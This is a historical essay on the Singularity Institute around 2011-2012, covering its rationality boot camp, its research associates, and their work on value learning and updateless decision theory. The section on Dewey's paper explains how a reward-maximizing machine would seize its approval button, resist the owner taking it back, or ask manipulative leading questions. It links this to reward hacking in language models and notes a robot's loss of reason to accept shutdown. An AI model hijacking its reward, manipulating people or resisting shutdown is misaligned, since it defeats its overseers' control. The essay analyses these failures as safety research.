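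He had little sense that the institute had the right team. By "impressive" he meant succeeding at something that many people have tried and few have managed. He saw no patents or successful products, and publications only in philosophy, which he considered of questionable relevance. Most of the fellows' papers fit that description, since they had gone to conferences on computing and philosophy. The institute was asking donors to trust that its people had rare insight and were unusually rational, and he thought such people should be able to show it in some field where others could check, even if building a Friendly AI didn't strictly require a patent.

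The institute answered that it was trying to publish in traditional academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations. It named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as supporters. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas without finding one. Vassar was also planning a "Persistent Problems Group" of experts and young scientists who would make sense of confusing subjects like nutrition, partly to demonstrate the institute's competence. The institute had also changed direction a lot. Yudkowsky, for example, had begun designing a programming language called Flare that might have impressed people, then decided it was the wrong problem to work on.

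Patents and products posed a different problem, because the institute wanted a Friendly AI to come before an unfriendly one, and publishing anything that helped people build AGI in general could work directly against that goal. Karnofsky thought the institute could safely release innovations in areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would bring in money and prestige and give it a hard test to pass. The institute disagreed but said it was still discussing the question.

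Translation turned out to be an unlucky example, because in 2017 Google researchers published a new design for translation software, the transformer, which became the basis of today's large language models. The institute was right that useful work in a harmless-looking area can speed up AI in general. But that does not show it had any discoveries worth hiding, and outsiders cannot tell whether a group is keeping a dangerous idea secret or has no ideas.

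Both sides rejected the argument that the institute deserved support however small its chance of success. Karnofsky called this a "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone out of their money by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth paying for. He had explained in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the number. He distrusted arguments that attached an enormous payoff to a probability nobody could estimate. Salamon's one-in-a-thousand argument to Blume has this weakness.

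Karnofsky decided to talk to Tallinn next, and they spoke by phone in May. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) again discussed how anyone could evaluate the team. Tallinn, a programmer for most of his life, vouched that its members were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But he admitted he knew little about their research, and thought their most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Although he was a donor, he also thought they had enough money for what they were doing. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to what actually happened.

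LessWrong readers discussed the February notes in *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*. One was surprised that nobody had answered Karnofsky's main point about impressive work. Another suggested that a good answer might have listed the visiting fellows' ideas and accomplishments and named the fellows the institute would hire if it had the money. Murray could have cited the conference papers and The Uncertain Future as some of the accomplishments. Naming people to hire would have been harder, because he told Karnofsky that the institute had no immediate plans for more funding.

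## Rationality Boot Camp, summer 2011

On 22 March 2011, Murray announced the replacement for the visiting fellowship in *Rationality Boot Camp*. He wrote that the institute had learned a lot from more than a year of visiting fellows and would now try something different. For ten weeks, from early June to mid-August, a group would live together in Berkeley and train in mental skills. The institute would again pay for room, board and airfare.

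He did not say what had been wrong with open-ended stays. It was probably the same problem that had led to the points system in Santa Clara, where some fellows found it hard to use their freedom well. A commenter who defended the new plan had been repeatedly surprised by how poorly unstructured activities work in practice and how useful skillful discipline can be.

The institute also had a reason to teach rationality in particular, which Muehlhauser explained later that year. Researchers cannot experiment with intelligence explosions, so they have to make the right predictions without results to correct them. Ordinary biases should therefore do more damage in this work than in a field with quick feedback. This is a good reason to want rational researchers, but it does not show that anyone knew how to produce them, which Murray hoped to find out.

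### Getting in

Murray had applicants fill in an online form about their degrees, jobs, accomplishments and top three ideas for making the world a better place, whereas Salamon had asked would-be fellows for an email. Promising applicants were then interviewed over Skype. The deadline was midnight on Friday 8 April, but Murray planned to accept good people as he found them and told readers to hurry.

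Everyone had to have read at least some of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected essays on rationality. Murray might assign more of them to people with gaps, and might turn away anyone who arrived without having done the reading. He also wanted a mix of people who had already been highly productive and people who already seemed to reason well. These preferences made sense for an institute looking for colleagues, but less so for testing a course, since such people had less to learn and would probably do well afterwards anyway.

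One reader repeatedly opened the form, decided they had none of these qualities, and closed it. They concluded that they now understood why the program included practice at being rejected.

The institute was still slow to answer. Applicants got no confirmation, so several sent the form twice. One person who applied within a day of the announcement was still waiting in late April, and had previously waited months to hear about the fellowship. Salamon apologized for not telling rejected fellowship applicants that they had been turned down. A Russian applicant pointed out that a visa would take one or two months, but Murray planned to make his final decisions only five or six weeks before the start.

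The boot camp had places for ten people, and Murray called the commitment "definitely all-consuming". A married engineer with a full-time job could not imagine getting ten weeks off and thought the program suited students and the unemployed. Salamon partly met this objection with *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, a one-week course that drew 112 applications for just over 20 places. The mini-camp was possible because the house rented for the long course came with a free week at the beginning.

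### What Murray promised

Six days a week, the participants would get up, meditate, cook and eat, attend lectures, do individual and group activities, and exercise together. They would practice Rejection Therapy, making requests that people will probably refuse, to become less afraid of refusal. They would switch games every few days to get used to novelty. At the end, some of them would go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, to learn desert survival and live in an "emotionally positive community".

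They would also learn to draw. Murray expected to take most of the exercises from Betty Edwards's book *Drawing on the Right Side of the Brain*. He thought drawing would teach people to notice details they usually missed, and show them they could do something that had seemed like a mysterious superpower. One commenter, who had never learned to draw and was working through the book at 28, said it had taken only a couple of weeks of fairly easy work to feel that way. Another thought the book's theory about the two halves of the brain was dubious, but that its largely traditional exercises were good.

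Murray's most ambitious promise was to find out which kinds of training worked. He would run A/B tests, which compare the results of two groups given different versions of the training. With ten participants, he could have detected only very large differences. With five people in each group, the better method has to raise scores by about two standard deviations for the test to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. That is enough to lift an average student above nearly 98 percent of the others. Letting everybody try both methods would make the test more sensitive, but a person who has learned a skill one way cannot unlearn it before trying the other.

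He would also have needed something to measure. A commenter warned that tests of rationality might have very little to do with what anyone cared about. American schools, for example, measure mathematical ability with tidy problems, so they never find out whether a student can recognize a mathematical problem in a messy situation. Similarly, a person might become good at clearing up confusing questions without getting better at changing their own behavior. The commenter asked how the institute had guarded against this and apparently received no answer.

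### 660 hours

The LessWrong user Vaniver was interested in going and wanted the program to succeed, but was pessimistic. Vaniver assumed 11 hours of training a day, as in the US Army, for a total of 660 hours over ten six-day weeks. A standard college course has 42 hours of classes, so Murray would have to fill the equivalent of a course and a half every week. Vaniver could see how to fill that time with push-ups but not with mental exercises.

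Those hours were worth $5,280 at California's minimum wage. Ten weeks of room, board and travel at the old Santa Clara rate would have cost the institute about $2,300 per person, so the participants contributed more than the institute did.

Vaniver mainly complained that Murray had given readers no reason to trust his judgment. Murray had not said whether the instructors had done anything similar, what alternatives to drawing he had considered, or how he would divide the time between building confidence and teaching rationality. Vaniver recommended starting with one week, which would reveal many of the problems that could wreck a longer program. Two weeks would suit people who had to use their vacations. The institute could also run two short camps with different schedules and compare them. This was good advice, and a series of short camps would also have made Murray's tests more informative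 by giving him many more people to test.

A former visiting fellow who had talked to Murray about the plan thought Vaniver was taking the military comparison too far. In the fellow's view, hard and worthwhile projects often involve fear, frustration and disapproval, and people have to learn to carry on regardless. Vaniver agreed that this was valuable but doubted that being able to keep lifting weights with aching muscles would help someone speak in public. Vaniver was still hoping for answers from Murray as the deadline approached, and another reader suggested applying anyway and asking him in the interview.

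The mini-camp was close to the trial Vaniver had wanted, but it ended on 4 June and classes at the long course began on 8 June, so there was little time to learn from it.

### Saying no

Some readers worried about pressure on participants. One asked whether participants could refuse particular activities. This reader did not feel obliged to do anything they had not specifically agreed to, and could not tell whether refusing would get them sent home. Another pointed out that historians have described real boot camps as a form of conditioning that encourages recruits to partly submerge their individuality. A third asked how the staff would recognize when an exercise was too much for somebody, since such a program assumes people are too cautious with themselves.

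Murray, who evidently wrote the reply on opting out, had not quite worked out how to handle it. He might tell serious candidates as much as possible about the activities, then give each a fixed number of "outs" for skipping them. Telling candidates about the activities was a good idea, but anyone who had used up their outs would still have faced the problem the reader had described. Refusing would have been harder than in an evening class, because participants would be living with the group in a house the institute paid for, and some might hope to work for the institute later.

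Strangers had not agreed to anything either. A reader objected that people normally expect a request to be sincere, and that Rejection Therapy exploits that expectation to benefit the person doing it. A participant later raised a similar objection after several members of the group asked passersby in Berkeley for money. He did not want to become someone who could do that, because he did not want other people to ask him.

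### The first three days of classes

That participant was John Faben, who started a blog about the course on 12 June. In *The first four days* (2011), he described the classes from Wednesday to Friday from memory and warned that he might already have tidied them into a better story. He was living with ten other people, whom he found bright and interesting.

On Wednesday, Murray talked for about an hour about meditation, which the group would do for half an hour a day. They practiced attending to their breath, then noting whether they were breathing in or out, and then noting bodily sensations, thoughts and emotions. The group then learned about nonviolent communication, a way of talking that separates observations and feelings from moral judgments. Faben thought the presenter made big claims for it, but according to its Wikipedia article, few published studies supported its effectiveness.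 He had not noticed anybody mention its principles since, though the timetable included another whole week of it.

Rejection Therapy followed on Thursday, with almost no explanation. Faben asked several people to swap T-shirts with him and went into at least three ice cream shops to ask for free ice cream. He enjoyed it but did not think it was useful. He was usually so shy of bothering people that he had recently avoided asking a pharmacist about mosquito bites, but he had very little trouble with the game. In March, a reader who had done similar exercises had recommended asking only for things one really wants, partly because the risk is then real. Faben's experience supports this advice, since he presumably did not need the T-shirts he asked for.

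Salamon taught that day's other class with cards from Wits & Wagers, a trivia game about numbers that hardly anyone knows, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth. In her "updating game", everybody wrote down a guess, explained their reasoning to the group, guessed again and then checked the answer. Suppose one player guesses 1978 on a hunch and another guesses 1963, remembering that the Soviet Union sent up a woman soon after its first man. The first player should move most of the way towards 1963, and the second should hardly move at all. (The answer is 1963.)

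Faben found that he didn't change his guesses enough after discussion, and thought other people changed theirs too much. The group kept no proper records, which he called "probably a mistake". It was, because a record of everyone's first and second guesses would have shown whether discussion brought people closer to the truth and who was moving too little or too much. The exercise was among the easiest in the course to measure, and it took place on the second day of a program that planned to track its results.

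In the next game, the participants paired up, guessed the answers to trivia questions and defended their guesses in a heated debate. Faben called it the rationalization game. Salamon wrote in a comment that it was called "changing course mid-stream", and that players should memorize what rationalizing feels like and practice changing their minds after arguing for something. Faben and his partner found it impossible, because people mostly rationalize to protect beliefs they are attached to, and neither of them could pretend to care about a fact they could look up within seconds. Faben later caught himself rationalizing about other subjects, and thought that hearing the idea spelled out might have been enough for him to notice it.

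On Friday, Muehlhauser taught body language. In one exercise, participants tried to hold eye contact for 15 minutes, and Faben looked away five times. He knew Scientologists used the same exercise and did not see the point of it. Muehlhauser replied in the comments that strong eye contact helps when listening, or when talking to high-status people.

Faben got more out of an exercise in giving reasons for beliefs instead of justifications. A reason here is whatever caused the belief. For example, Faben believed his blog post was in Arial because he remembered choosing that font and because the letters looked like text he had heard called Arial. If he had looked at the font menu after somebody challenged him, the menu would have been a justification. He found the exercise "quite illuminating" and harder with beliefs that mattered to him. In another class, he had to list five examples of a category,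 such as colors or times he had been surprised. That class was too short for him to tell whether it helped.

### Salamon's answer

Overall, Faben expected to enjoy the summer and benefit from it, but not to learn much from the lessons. Salamon thanked him for the summaries and suggested that he write separately about how to master a skill and whether it was worth mastering. She found that she could hardly change how she thought if she spent a course wondering whether it was silly, because changing required trusting the exercises long enough to try them properly. She advised him to keep his learning separate from his input on what was useful.

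She also said that rationality is in some ways easier to learn than to teach, and that if the course worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it. Another commenter thought Faben was inviting a nocebo effect, in which an activity fails because a person expects it to. A third disagreed that people have to believe in an exercise to take it seriously. This commenter studied mathematics because it sometimes helped their work and they had no better plan, even though they didn't particularly enjoy it and usually didn't know how it would help.

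Salamon's answer was reasonable advice for a student, since a person who argues with every exercise will not learn much from any of them. But it made the course harder to judge. If an exercise fails, the teacher can blame the student for not plunging in, and if it succeeds, the student's enthusiasm may be the main reason. Only a comparison between methods, with participants about equally enthusiastic about both, could separate the effect of the exercise from that of enthusiasm. Salamon did want criticism. She told Faben that the institute was running the course "mostly to learn how to run such programs".

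### Charts, odds and elephants

Faben tried to follow her advice the next week, when each morning's subject was "mind charting". In *Mind Charting* (2011), he explained that a participant picked something they did, wrote down why, asked why they wanted that, and continued until they reached something they wanted for its own sake. The exercise came with a psychological theory called Connection Theory. According to the theory, people always believe that they will permanently achieve everything they want for its own sake, and they adjust their other beliefs to fit this as elegantly as they can.

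Faben found this entirely unconvincing. Despair is an obvious counterexample, since people sometimes believe they can't have what they want most. A defender could reply that such people must want something else even more, but if that reply is always available, no observation can count against the theory.

He gave it a serious try anyway. On Tuesday, whenever he wanted to argue with the theory, he made a tally mark and postponed the argument. By the end of the session he had 25 marks and had made a lot of progress, as he reported in *Mind Charting II & Eliezer's Exercises* (2011). On Wednesday, however, he felt he was inventing explanations for his actions to make the chart fit. This is rationalization, the habit that Salamon's game was supposed to help him notice. He was still glad he had done the exercise, because he had learned several things about his motives.

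In the afternoons, Yudkowsky tried out material for his rationality book on the group, much as he had on Kaj the year before. He gave them 30 seconds to invent an airtight argument that the sky is green. One participant argued that plants are green and must have evolved to match the sky. The lesson was to be suspicious of any style of argument that can prove something so plainly false. The group also looked for ways to abuse good techniques, and for questions on which people are likely to deceive themselves, such as whether they will really stop after two cookies or whether they are more moral than average.

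*Mind Charting III & Eliezer's Exercises II* (2011) includes an example from an impromptu talk by Yudkowsky on Bayes' theorem. Three barrels hold ten balls each. Two of them contain nine green balls and one red, and the third contains five of each. Someone draws a red ball from a random barrel and wants to know which kind of barrel it came from.

- Before the draw, the odds are 2 to 1 that the barrel is mostly green.
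- A mostly green barrel gives a red ball one time in ten, and the mixed barrel gives one five times in ten.
- Multiplying each side of the odds by its chance gives 2 × 1 to 1 × 5, or 2 to 5.

The probability that the barrel is mostly green therefore falls from 67 percent to 29 percent. Counting gives the same answer, because two of the seven red balls are in mostly green barrels. Faben had not seen the odds method before and found it useful, but he preferred counting for a second problem, about testing for a disease. That evening there was a short talk on how people see patterns in noise, followed by four hours of poker, in which he won $2.

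Lincoln Quirk, another participant, wrote about a later part of the course in *Internal Family Systems* (2011). The title refers to a psychotherapy that treats a person's conflicting motives as separate "parts", all with good intentions. Quirk called these parts elephants, after the image of reason as a rider on an elephant. A participant would choose a habit they regretted, recall a particular occasion, and picture the part responsible as a character. Then they would ask the character what it was trying to achieve and what it feared, and if possible reach an agreement with it.

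Quirk had little success using this on his own procrastination, but friends he guided through it reported some, so he was inclined to think it had merit. Their reports are weak evidence, since friends tend to be kind and a problem may ease without treatment, but he made only a modest claim.

### What came of the tests

Murray had told readers that the institute would definitely write a detailed curriculum and a postmortem for its own use, and that he expected to publish most or all of this material. The institute appears to have published neither document, nor the results of the A/B tests. The staff may have run some comparisons privately, but Faben described none in the first two weeks, and Quirk mentioned none when he looked back on the course in November 2011.

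Quirk remembered three to six hours of sessions a day, or 180 to 360 hours over ten six-day weeks, which is at most 55 percent of what Vaniver had feared. The subjects included probability, economics, fashion, persuasion, therapy techniques, memory, drawing, business and philanthropy. Covering so many subjects in ten weeks would have made it difficult to tell which part had helped.

He had become close enough to several of the others that he thought he could visit any of them whenever he liked. He was no longer doing explicit training but often used what he had learned. He already seemed more successful than before the camp, but didn't know whether the camp was the cause.

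The institute could easily have helped him answer that question. It had more good applicants than places, so it could have chosen the last few participants at random and kept in touch with the finalists who missed out. Only a large effect would have been detectable in a group of ten, but the institute could have enlarged the sample each time it ran a course.

At least one of the games may have survived. Patheos' *Play Along with Rationality Camp at Home!* describes an "Updating Game" that participants in a later camp played on a computer, which can easily keep the records that were missing in June 2011. The Updating Game came with a "Calibration Game", in which players answer a question, say how sure they are, and win or lose points accordingly.

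### The end of the residential program

Murray resigned at the end of the summer to start a business related to his interest in making people more effective. The institute did not repeat the ten-week course, although he had hoped to hold several like it each year if all went well. It also did not go back to housing a group of fellows together.

His departure did not lead the institute to give up teaching rationality. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the incorporation papers for a separate organization, first called the Feynman Foundation and later the Center for Applied Rationality, are dated 18 July 2011. The Boot Camp was then in its sixth week, so the founders cannot have waited for its results. The new group's first three courses in 2012 lasted three, three and eight days, close to the length Vaniver had recommended.

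The institute made the separation official in its strategic plan, in which it committed to encouraging a new organization to teach courses like the mini-camp and the Boot Camp so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI research. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a short announcement dated 26 August, presented the plan as part of an effort to be more open. Muehlhauser later gave as another reason that many people did not see what rationality training had to do with AI, and that with two organizations they could support either one without the other. Yudkowsky was helping to set up the new group and planned to return to AI full-time once it was running.

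The institute still hoped to bring young people together in the summer, but it now wanted to select them more strictly and focus on research. If its yearly income grew by $500,000, it would hold a two-week program for students who had qualified for mathematics or computing olympiad training or shown similar talent. They would learn about decision theory and related subjects and try their own research. If its income stayed the same, the institute would invite four to eight more research associates, who would not need housing.

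## The research associates, 2011–2012

The research associate program was still new in August 2011, when the Singularity Institute decided to invite four to eight more associates. An announcement earlier that year had introduced three. *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the institute's fundraising appeal of 22 July, lists the program's launch among the institute's achievements since the beginning of 2010.

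### Terms and members

Associates received no salary. The institute helped with costs, such as travel to present relevant academic work at a conference, but it could not afford to support any of them full-time. This arrangement let it support some extra research at almost no cost. In December, Michael Anissimov (2011) reported in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* that the institute had about $500,000 in the bank and a payroll of about $350,000 a year for seven staff. The money was almost enough to last through 2012, provided the institute hired no more researchers.

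Paid research cost much more. In February 2012 the institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write one paper on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, according to the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012).

The Singularity Institute's strategic plan was for associates to work with its paid researchers on open problems in Friendly AI theory, and for new associates to specialize in AI, decision theory and "ancillary fields". The first step was to clarify what the open problems were, and this went slowly. Muehlhauser's *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) promised a series of articles by Yudkowsky on these problems for late August 2012, and in late September a reader asked whether it was still coming. Muehlhauser also wrote that he had never expected researchers and associates to be solving the problems by the end of 2012. In practice,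 associates seem to have worked on whatever already interested them.

The institute apparently chose associates by invitation. MIRI (2012) asked newsletter readers that July to apply as interns, visiting fellows or remote researchers, but did not mention associates. Staff also met potential researchers throughout the winter to gauge their interest and abilities. Several associates already had a record that staff could review. Daniel Dewey had written a paper, Vladimir Slepnev had been posting about decision theory on LessWrong, and Kaj Sotala had lived in the Santa Clara house. These records were a better basis for choosing people than the emails Salamon had used to select the early fellows.

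The institute's pages confirm seven associates by name:

- Dewey had the title by December 2011, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012).
- Slepnev joined on 1 December 2011 by his own account, and Muehlhauser called him an associate the following July.
- Paul Christiano, Tyrrell McAllister, János Kramar and Mihaly Barasz joined in January 2012. Their names are in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), which places Barasz at Google Switzerland.
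- Kaj was a new associate in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012).

Muehlhauser counted half a dozen new associates between August 2011 and July 2012. Six joined from December onward, so Dewey was probably an associate before August.

The institute also brought back the visiting fellowship in January 2012, but it would now host only one or two fellows at a time, each for a period that suited them. Jake Nebel, a philosophy undergraduate at Princeton, came for the last week of January.

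### Dewey's agent that learns what to value

Dewey's best-known paper from this period, *Learning What to Value*, was public before the associates program appeared in the July appeal. On 25 April 2011, Tim Tyler (2011) shared its abstract in a Usenet post of the same title and called it one of the most important and interesting papers on the philosophy of machine intelligence that he had come across lately. Springer published the paper later that year in the proceedings of the AGI conference that Google hosted in August.

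In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) asked how to design a machine that would still act as intended after an intelligence explosion. He compared several designs based on AIXI. The simplest uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward after each step and tries to maximize the total. The designers hope to arrange the rewards so that only good behavior earns a high total.

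Suppose a household machine earns one point whenever its owner presses a button to approve of a clean room. If it can clean ten rooms a day, cleaning earns it ten points a day. If it takes the button and presses it once a second, it earns 86,400. The machine may understand that the owner wanted clean rooms, but it has no reason to act on that, because its goal is the total. It also has a reason to stop the owner from taking the button back. A weak machine cannot get hold of the button, so the owner might see years of good behavior before anything goes wrong.

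The institute accepted this point and set reward maximizers aside in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, citing Dewey on the danger that such an agent will hijack its own reward. Its other reason was that an agent with no model of itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware, and so may never become superintelligent. This is somewhat reassuring about the simplest reward maximizers, but they could still learn what a button does without a model of themselves.

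The designers can instead give the machine a fixed utility function that scores the complete record of what the machine does and observes. If the function counts clean rooms, pressing the button adds nothing to the score. The machine also has no reason to replace the function with an easier one, because it judges that plan by its current function, and the plan leaves the rooms dirty. This solves the button problem, but the designers must write down everything they value before they switch the machine on.

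Dewey proposed giving the agent many possible utility functions and a rule for judging, from the evidence, how likely each is to be the right one. The agent then gives each action *a* this value:

**value of *a* = Σₕ P(h | a) × [ Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h) ]**

Here *h* is a possible complete history up to some final date, and *u* is one of the utility functions. P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*, given everything that has happened so far. The bracketed term is the history's average score across the utility functions, with each function weighted by its probability given that history.

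For example, a gardening machine assigns a 60 percent chance to its owner wanting a mown lawn and a 40 percent chance to the owner wanting a meadow. It can mow now, leave the grass alone, or spend a day asking, which lowers its score by one point. The owner's answer is reliable.

| Action | Score if the owner wants a lawn | Score if the owner wants a meadow | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mow now | 10 | −20 | −2 |
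| Leave the grass | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask, then do as the owner says | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The owner most likely wants a lawn, but mowing is the worst choice because a mistake destroys the meadow, so the machine asks. It would still ask if the owner gave the wrong answer one time in ten, since asking would then have an expected score of 7.2. As long as its rule of evidence is sensible, the machine also has no reason to press an approval button itself, because doing so would teach it nothing about what the owner wants.

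The machine's choices now depend on P(u | h), the rule of evidence, which the designers have to supply. Suppose a mown lawn scores 20 instead of 10, and the designers tell the machine to believe whatever the owner says. An honest question is worth 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 9 = 15 points. But if a leading question would always make the owner say "lawn", it is worth 19, so the machine asks the leading question. Under a better rule, that answer would not count as evidence, so the machine would still give the lawn a probability of 60 percent, and the leading question would be worth only 3 points.

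*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this problem formally. It gives the conditions under which an agent that learns its values has a motive to influence which values it learns, and describes an "indifferent" agent without that motive. The scales of the utility functions also matter. In the example, the temptation arose only when the lawn's score doubled, and the formula does not determine how many points on one utility function equal a point on another.

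A LessWrong post, *Value learners & wireheading*, contains a more basic criticism. The bracket in the formula gives a single number for each history, so it is itself a utility function of histories, and Dewey's learner is mathematically the same as the agent with a fixed utility function. This is correct, but the proposal can still be useful, because designers may find it easier to describe what counts as evidence about human values than to describe the values. The post also considers a system that starts with one utility function and changes it by fixed rules as observations come in. That system can develop in surprising ways, including some that resemble seizing the reward.

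Dewey's paper gave later researchers a starting point and, according to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, introduced the proposal itself. *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about advanced AI, still described it as the main paper on the subject within AI safety. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley developed a related idea, a game in which a person knows the goal and a robot has to infer it by watching. A robot that is unsure of the goal has some reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's decision to do so is evidence that the robot was about to make a mistake. The robot loses that reason if it becomes certain of the goal, even if it is wrong.

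Companies that train language models on people's ratings usually fit one model of what the raters like, then train the language model to score highly on it. This method learns values from evidence, as Dewey wanted, but mostly drops the uncertainty that makes the gardening machine ask questions. The language model can then pursue the learned score as it would a reward button, which is one source of reward hacking.

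### Updateless decision theory

Slepnev worked on how an agent should choose when its environment contains predictions or copies of its own reasoning. An ordinary agent observes something, updates its beliefs, and picks the act that then looks best. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, the agent instead follows the policy that would have looked best before the observation.

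The difference shows up in a game where a reliable predictor tosses a coin and explains the rules to an agent. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin comes up tails. An agent that updates on this refuses, because paying now only loses $100. The updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

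Many people feel that the agent is throwing away $100, and they are right about the world it finds itself in. The argument for paying is that an agent that pays will end up much richer over many such games with different coins. Paying is harder to defend in a game that happens only once, after the agent knows it has lost.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is simpler because the agent observes nothing before it chooses. One box holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the closed box or both. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in place, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. The updateless answer is to take only the closed box, because a perfect predictor has in effect run the agent's own program, which must give the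 same result in the prediction and in the actual choice. Taking only the closed box therefore yields $1 million, while taking both yields $1,000.

The updateless agent must therefore work out what would follow if its program returned one answer or the other. This is surprisingly difficult for a real program, because it will return only one of the answers, and any question about the other starts from a false premise. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so "if seven is even, the closed box is empty" is true. Likewise, for an agent that will take both boxes, "if it takes one box, it gets a million dollars" and "if it takes one box, it gets nothing" are both true.

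### How a proof can mislead the agent

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) offers one way to deal with this. He wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program, U, which contains the agent as a smaller program, A. U calls A once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. A has access to the source code of both programs. If A returns 1, it takes only the closed box and U returns 1,000,000. If A returns 2, it takes both boxes and U returns 1,000.

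The obvious design is for A to search for proofs about its own actions in a formal system, S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers, so S can prove statements about the programs A and U. The agent goes through the possible proofs in some order until it has found a payoff for each action, then takes the action with the higher payoff.

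This can go badly wrong. Consider the statement "if A returns 1, U returns 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof of this statement, and A finds it before the proof that returning 1 pays a million.
2. A also finds the proof that returning 2 pays 1,000. Since 1,000 is better than 0, it returns 2.
3. A has not returned 1, so the "if" part of the statement is false, and the whole statement is true.

The statement would therefore be true if S could prove it. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So if S can verify the three steps, the misleading proof exists. The agent finds it, takes both boxes and loses $999,000, without having believed anything false.

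Whether S can verify the steps depends on the order in which the agent looks at proofs. An earlier version of the theory stopped the search at a set length, which Slepnev considered a "magic constant" because the programmer had no basis in the world for choosing it. Readers suggested ignoring a proof about an action if there is a shorter proof that the agent won't take that action. People had already proposed this on a decision theory mailing list, and Slepnev replied that rigging the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat it.

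### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov's solution needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical black box that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. To find out whether a proof exists, the agent describes a program that would search through every proof in S and stop on finding the right one, then asks the oracle whether that program ever stops. The agent no longer needs a length limit, and the order of the proofs no longer matters.

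The agent then follows three steps:

1. For each action, ask whether S proves that the agent will not take it. If so, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that S proves "if A returns this action, U returns this payoff". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe. It looks perverse, because the agent may do something terrible merely because S proves that it won't. But as long as S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, S never proves that the agent won't take an action, so the agent never has to carry out the threat.

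In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from the code of U alone that returning 1 pays 1,000,000 and returning 2 pays 1,000. Because S is sound, it cannot also prove a wrong payoff. Suppose it proved that returning 1 pays 42. Since U cannot return two different numbers, S could combine the two results to prove that A does not return 1. A would then return 1 in its first step, and S would have proved something false. A therefore finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box.

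Slepnev had first written that a misleading proof would make S inconsistent, meaning that S would prove a contradiction. He corrected the post after a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound. The distinction matters because the whole argument cannot be carried out within S. In reply to another question, Slepnev confirmed that S cannot prove that the misleading proofs don't exist. Someone reasoning outside S, and assuming that S is sound, can conclude that the agent will take one box. The agent cannot reach that conclusion within S, so it never finds a proof that one of its options is impossible.

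The same method solves a symmetrical Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate but each has an incentive to betray the other. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual betrayal, and both run program A. Because the two copies must act alike, S proves that cooperating yields 3 and betraying yields 1, so the agent cooperates. A does not need to be told that the other player is a copy of itself, because it can work that out from the code.

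If the programs or the payoffs differ, S may be unable to prove what the other player will do, and the agent gives up in step 2. One reader suggested counting an unknown payoff as zero. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work but did not want to call its choice optimal. He thought the theory gave a good account of "fair" problems, where the needed proofs are easy to find, but not of even slightly unfair ones.

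The agent is not a design for an AI, because it needs an impossible device. Slepnev said in the comments that the aim of the research so far was only to define mathematically what optimizing means, not to build a good optimizer. The model achieved this by giving an exact sense in which an agent inside a predictable world can choose the best action.

### Later work on the proof-searching agent

Other writers on LessWrong soon extended the model. In March 2012 one posted an explicit example of a misleading proof that makes itself true, and that August another version replaced the all-or-nothing proofs with probabilities for logical statements. Using probabilities creates a related problem, because an agent that is certain it will not take an action must divide by zero to calculate what would follow if it did. Playing chicken prevents this too, since the agent can never prove in advance that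 it will avoid an action.

A group that included two more associates, Barasz and Christiano, as well as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, extended the work to players with different programs. Their paper, which LessWrong readers discussed in June 2013, describes a player that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two such players meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, even if the two programs look quite different. The player also avoids being exploited, since it betrays an opponent that always betrays.

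*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) is a tutorial that translates Slepnev's agent into provability logic, a simple language for statements about what a formal system can prove. An ordinary computer can decide every question in that language, so researchers could calculate an agent's behavior without an oracle. Later versions in this logic also did not need the chicken rule, and a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length brought the results closer to programs that somebody could run. LessWrong writers still cited the 2011 post in 2023, in one case while proposing a new solution to misleading proofs. The unfair problems have been much harder to solve.

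### What an unpaid title could add

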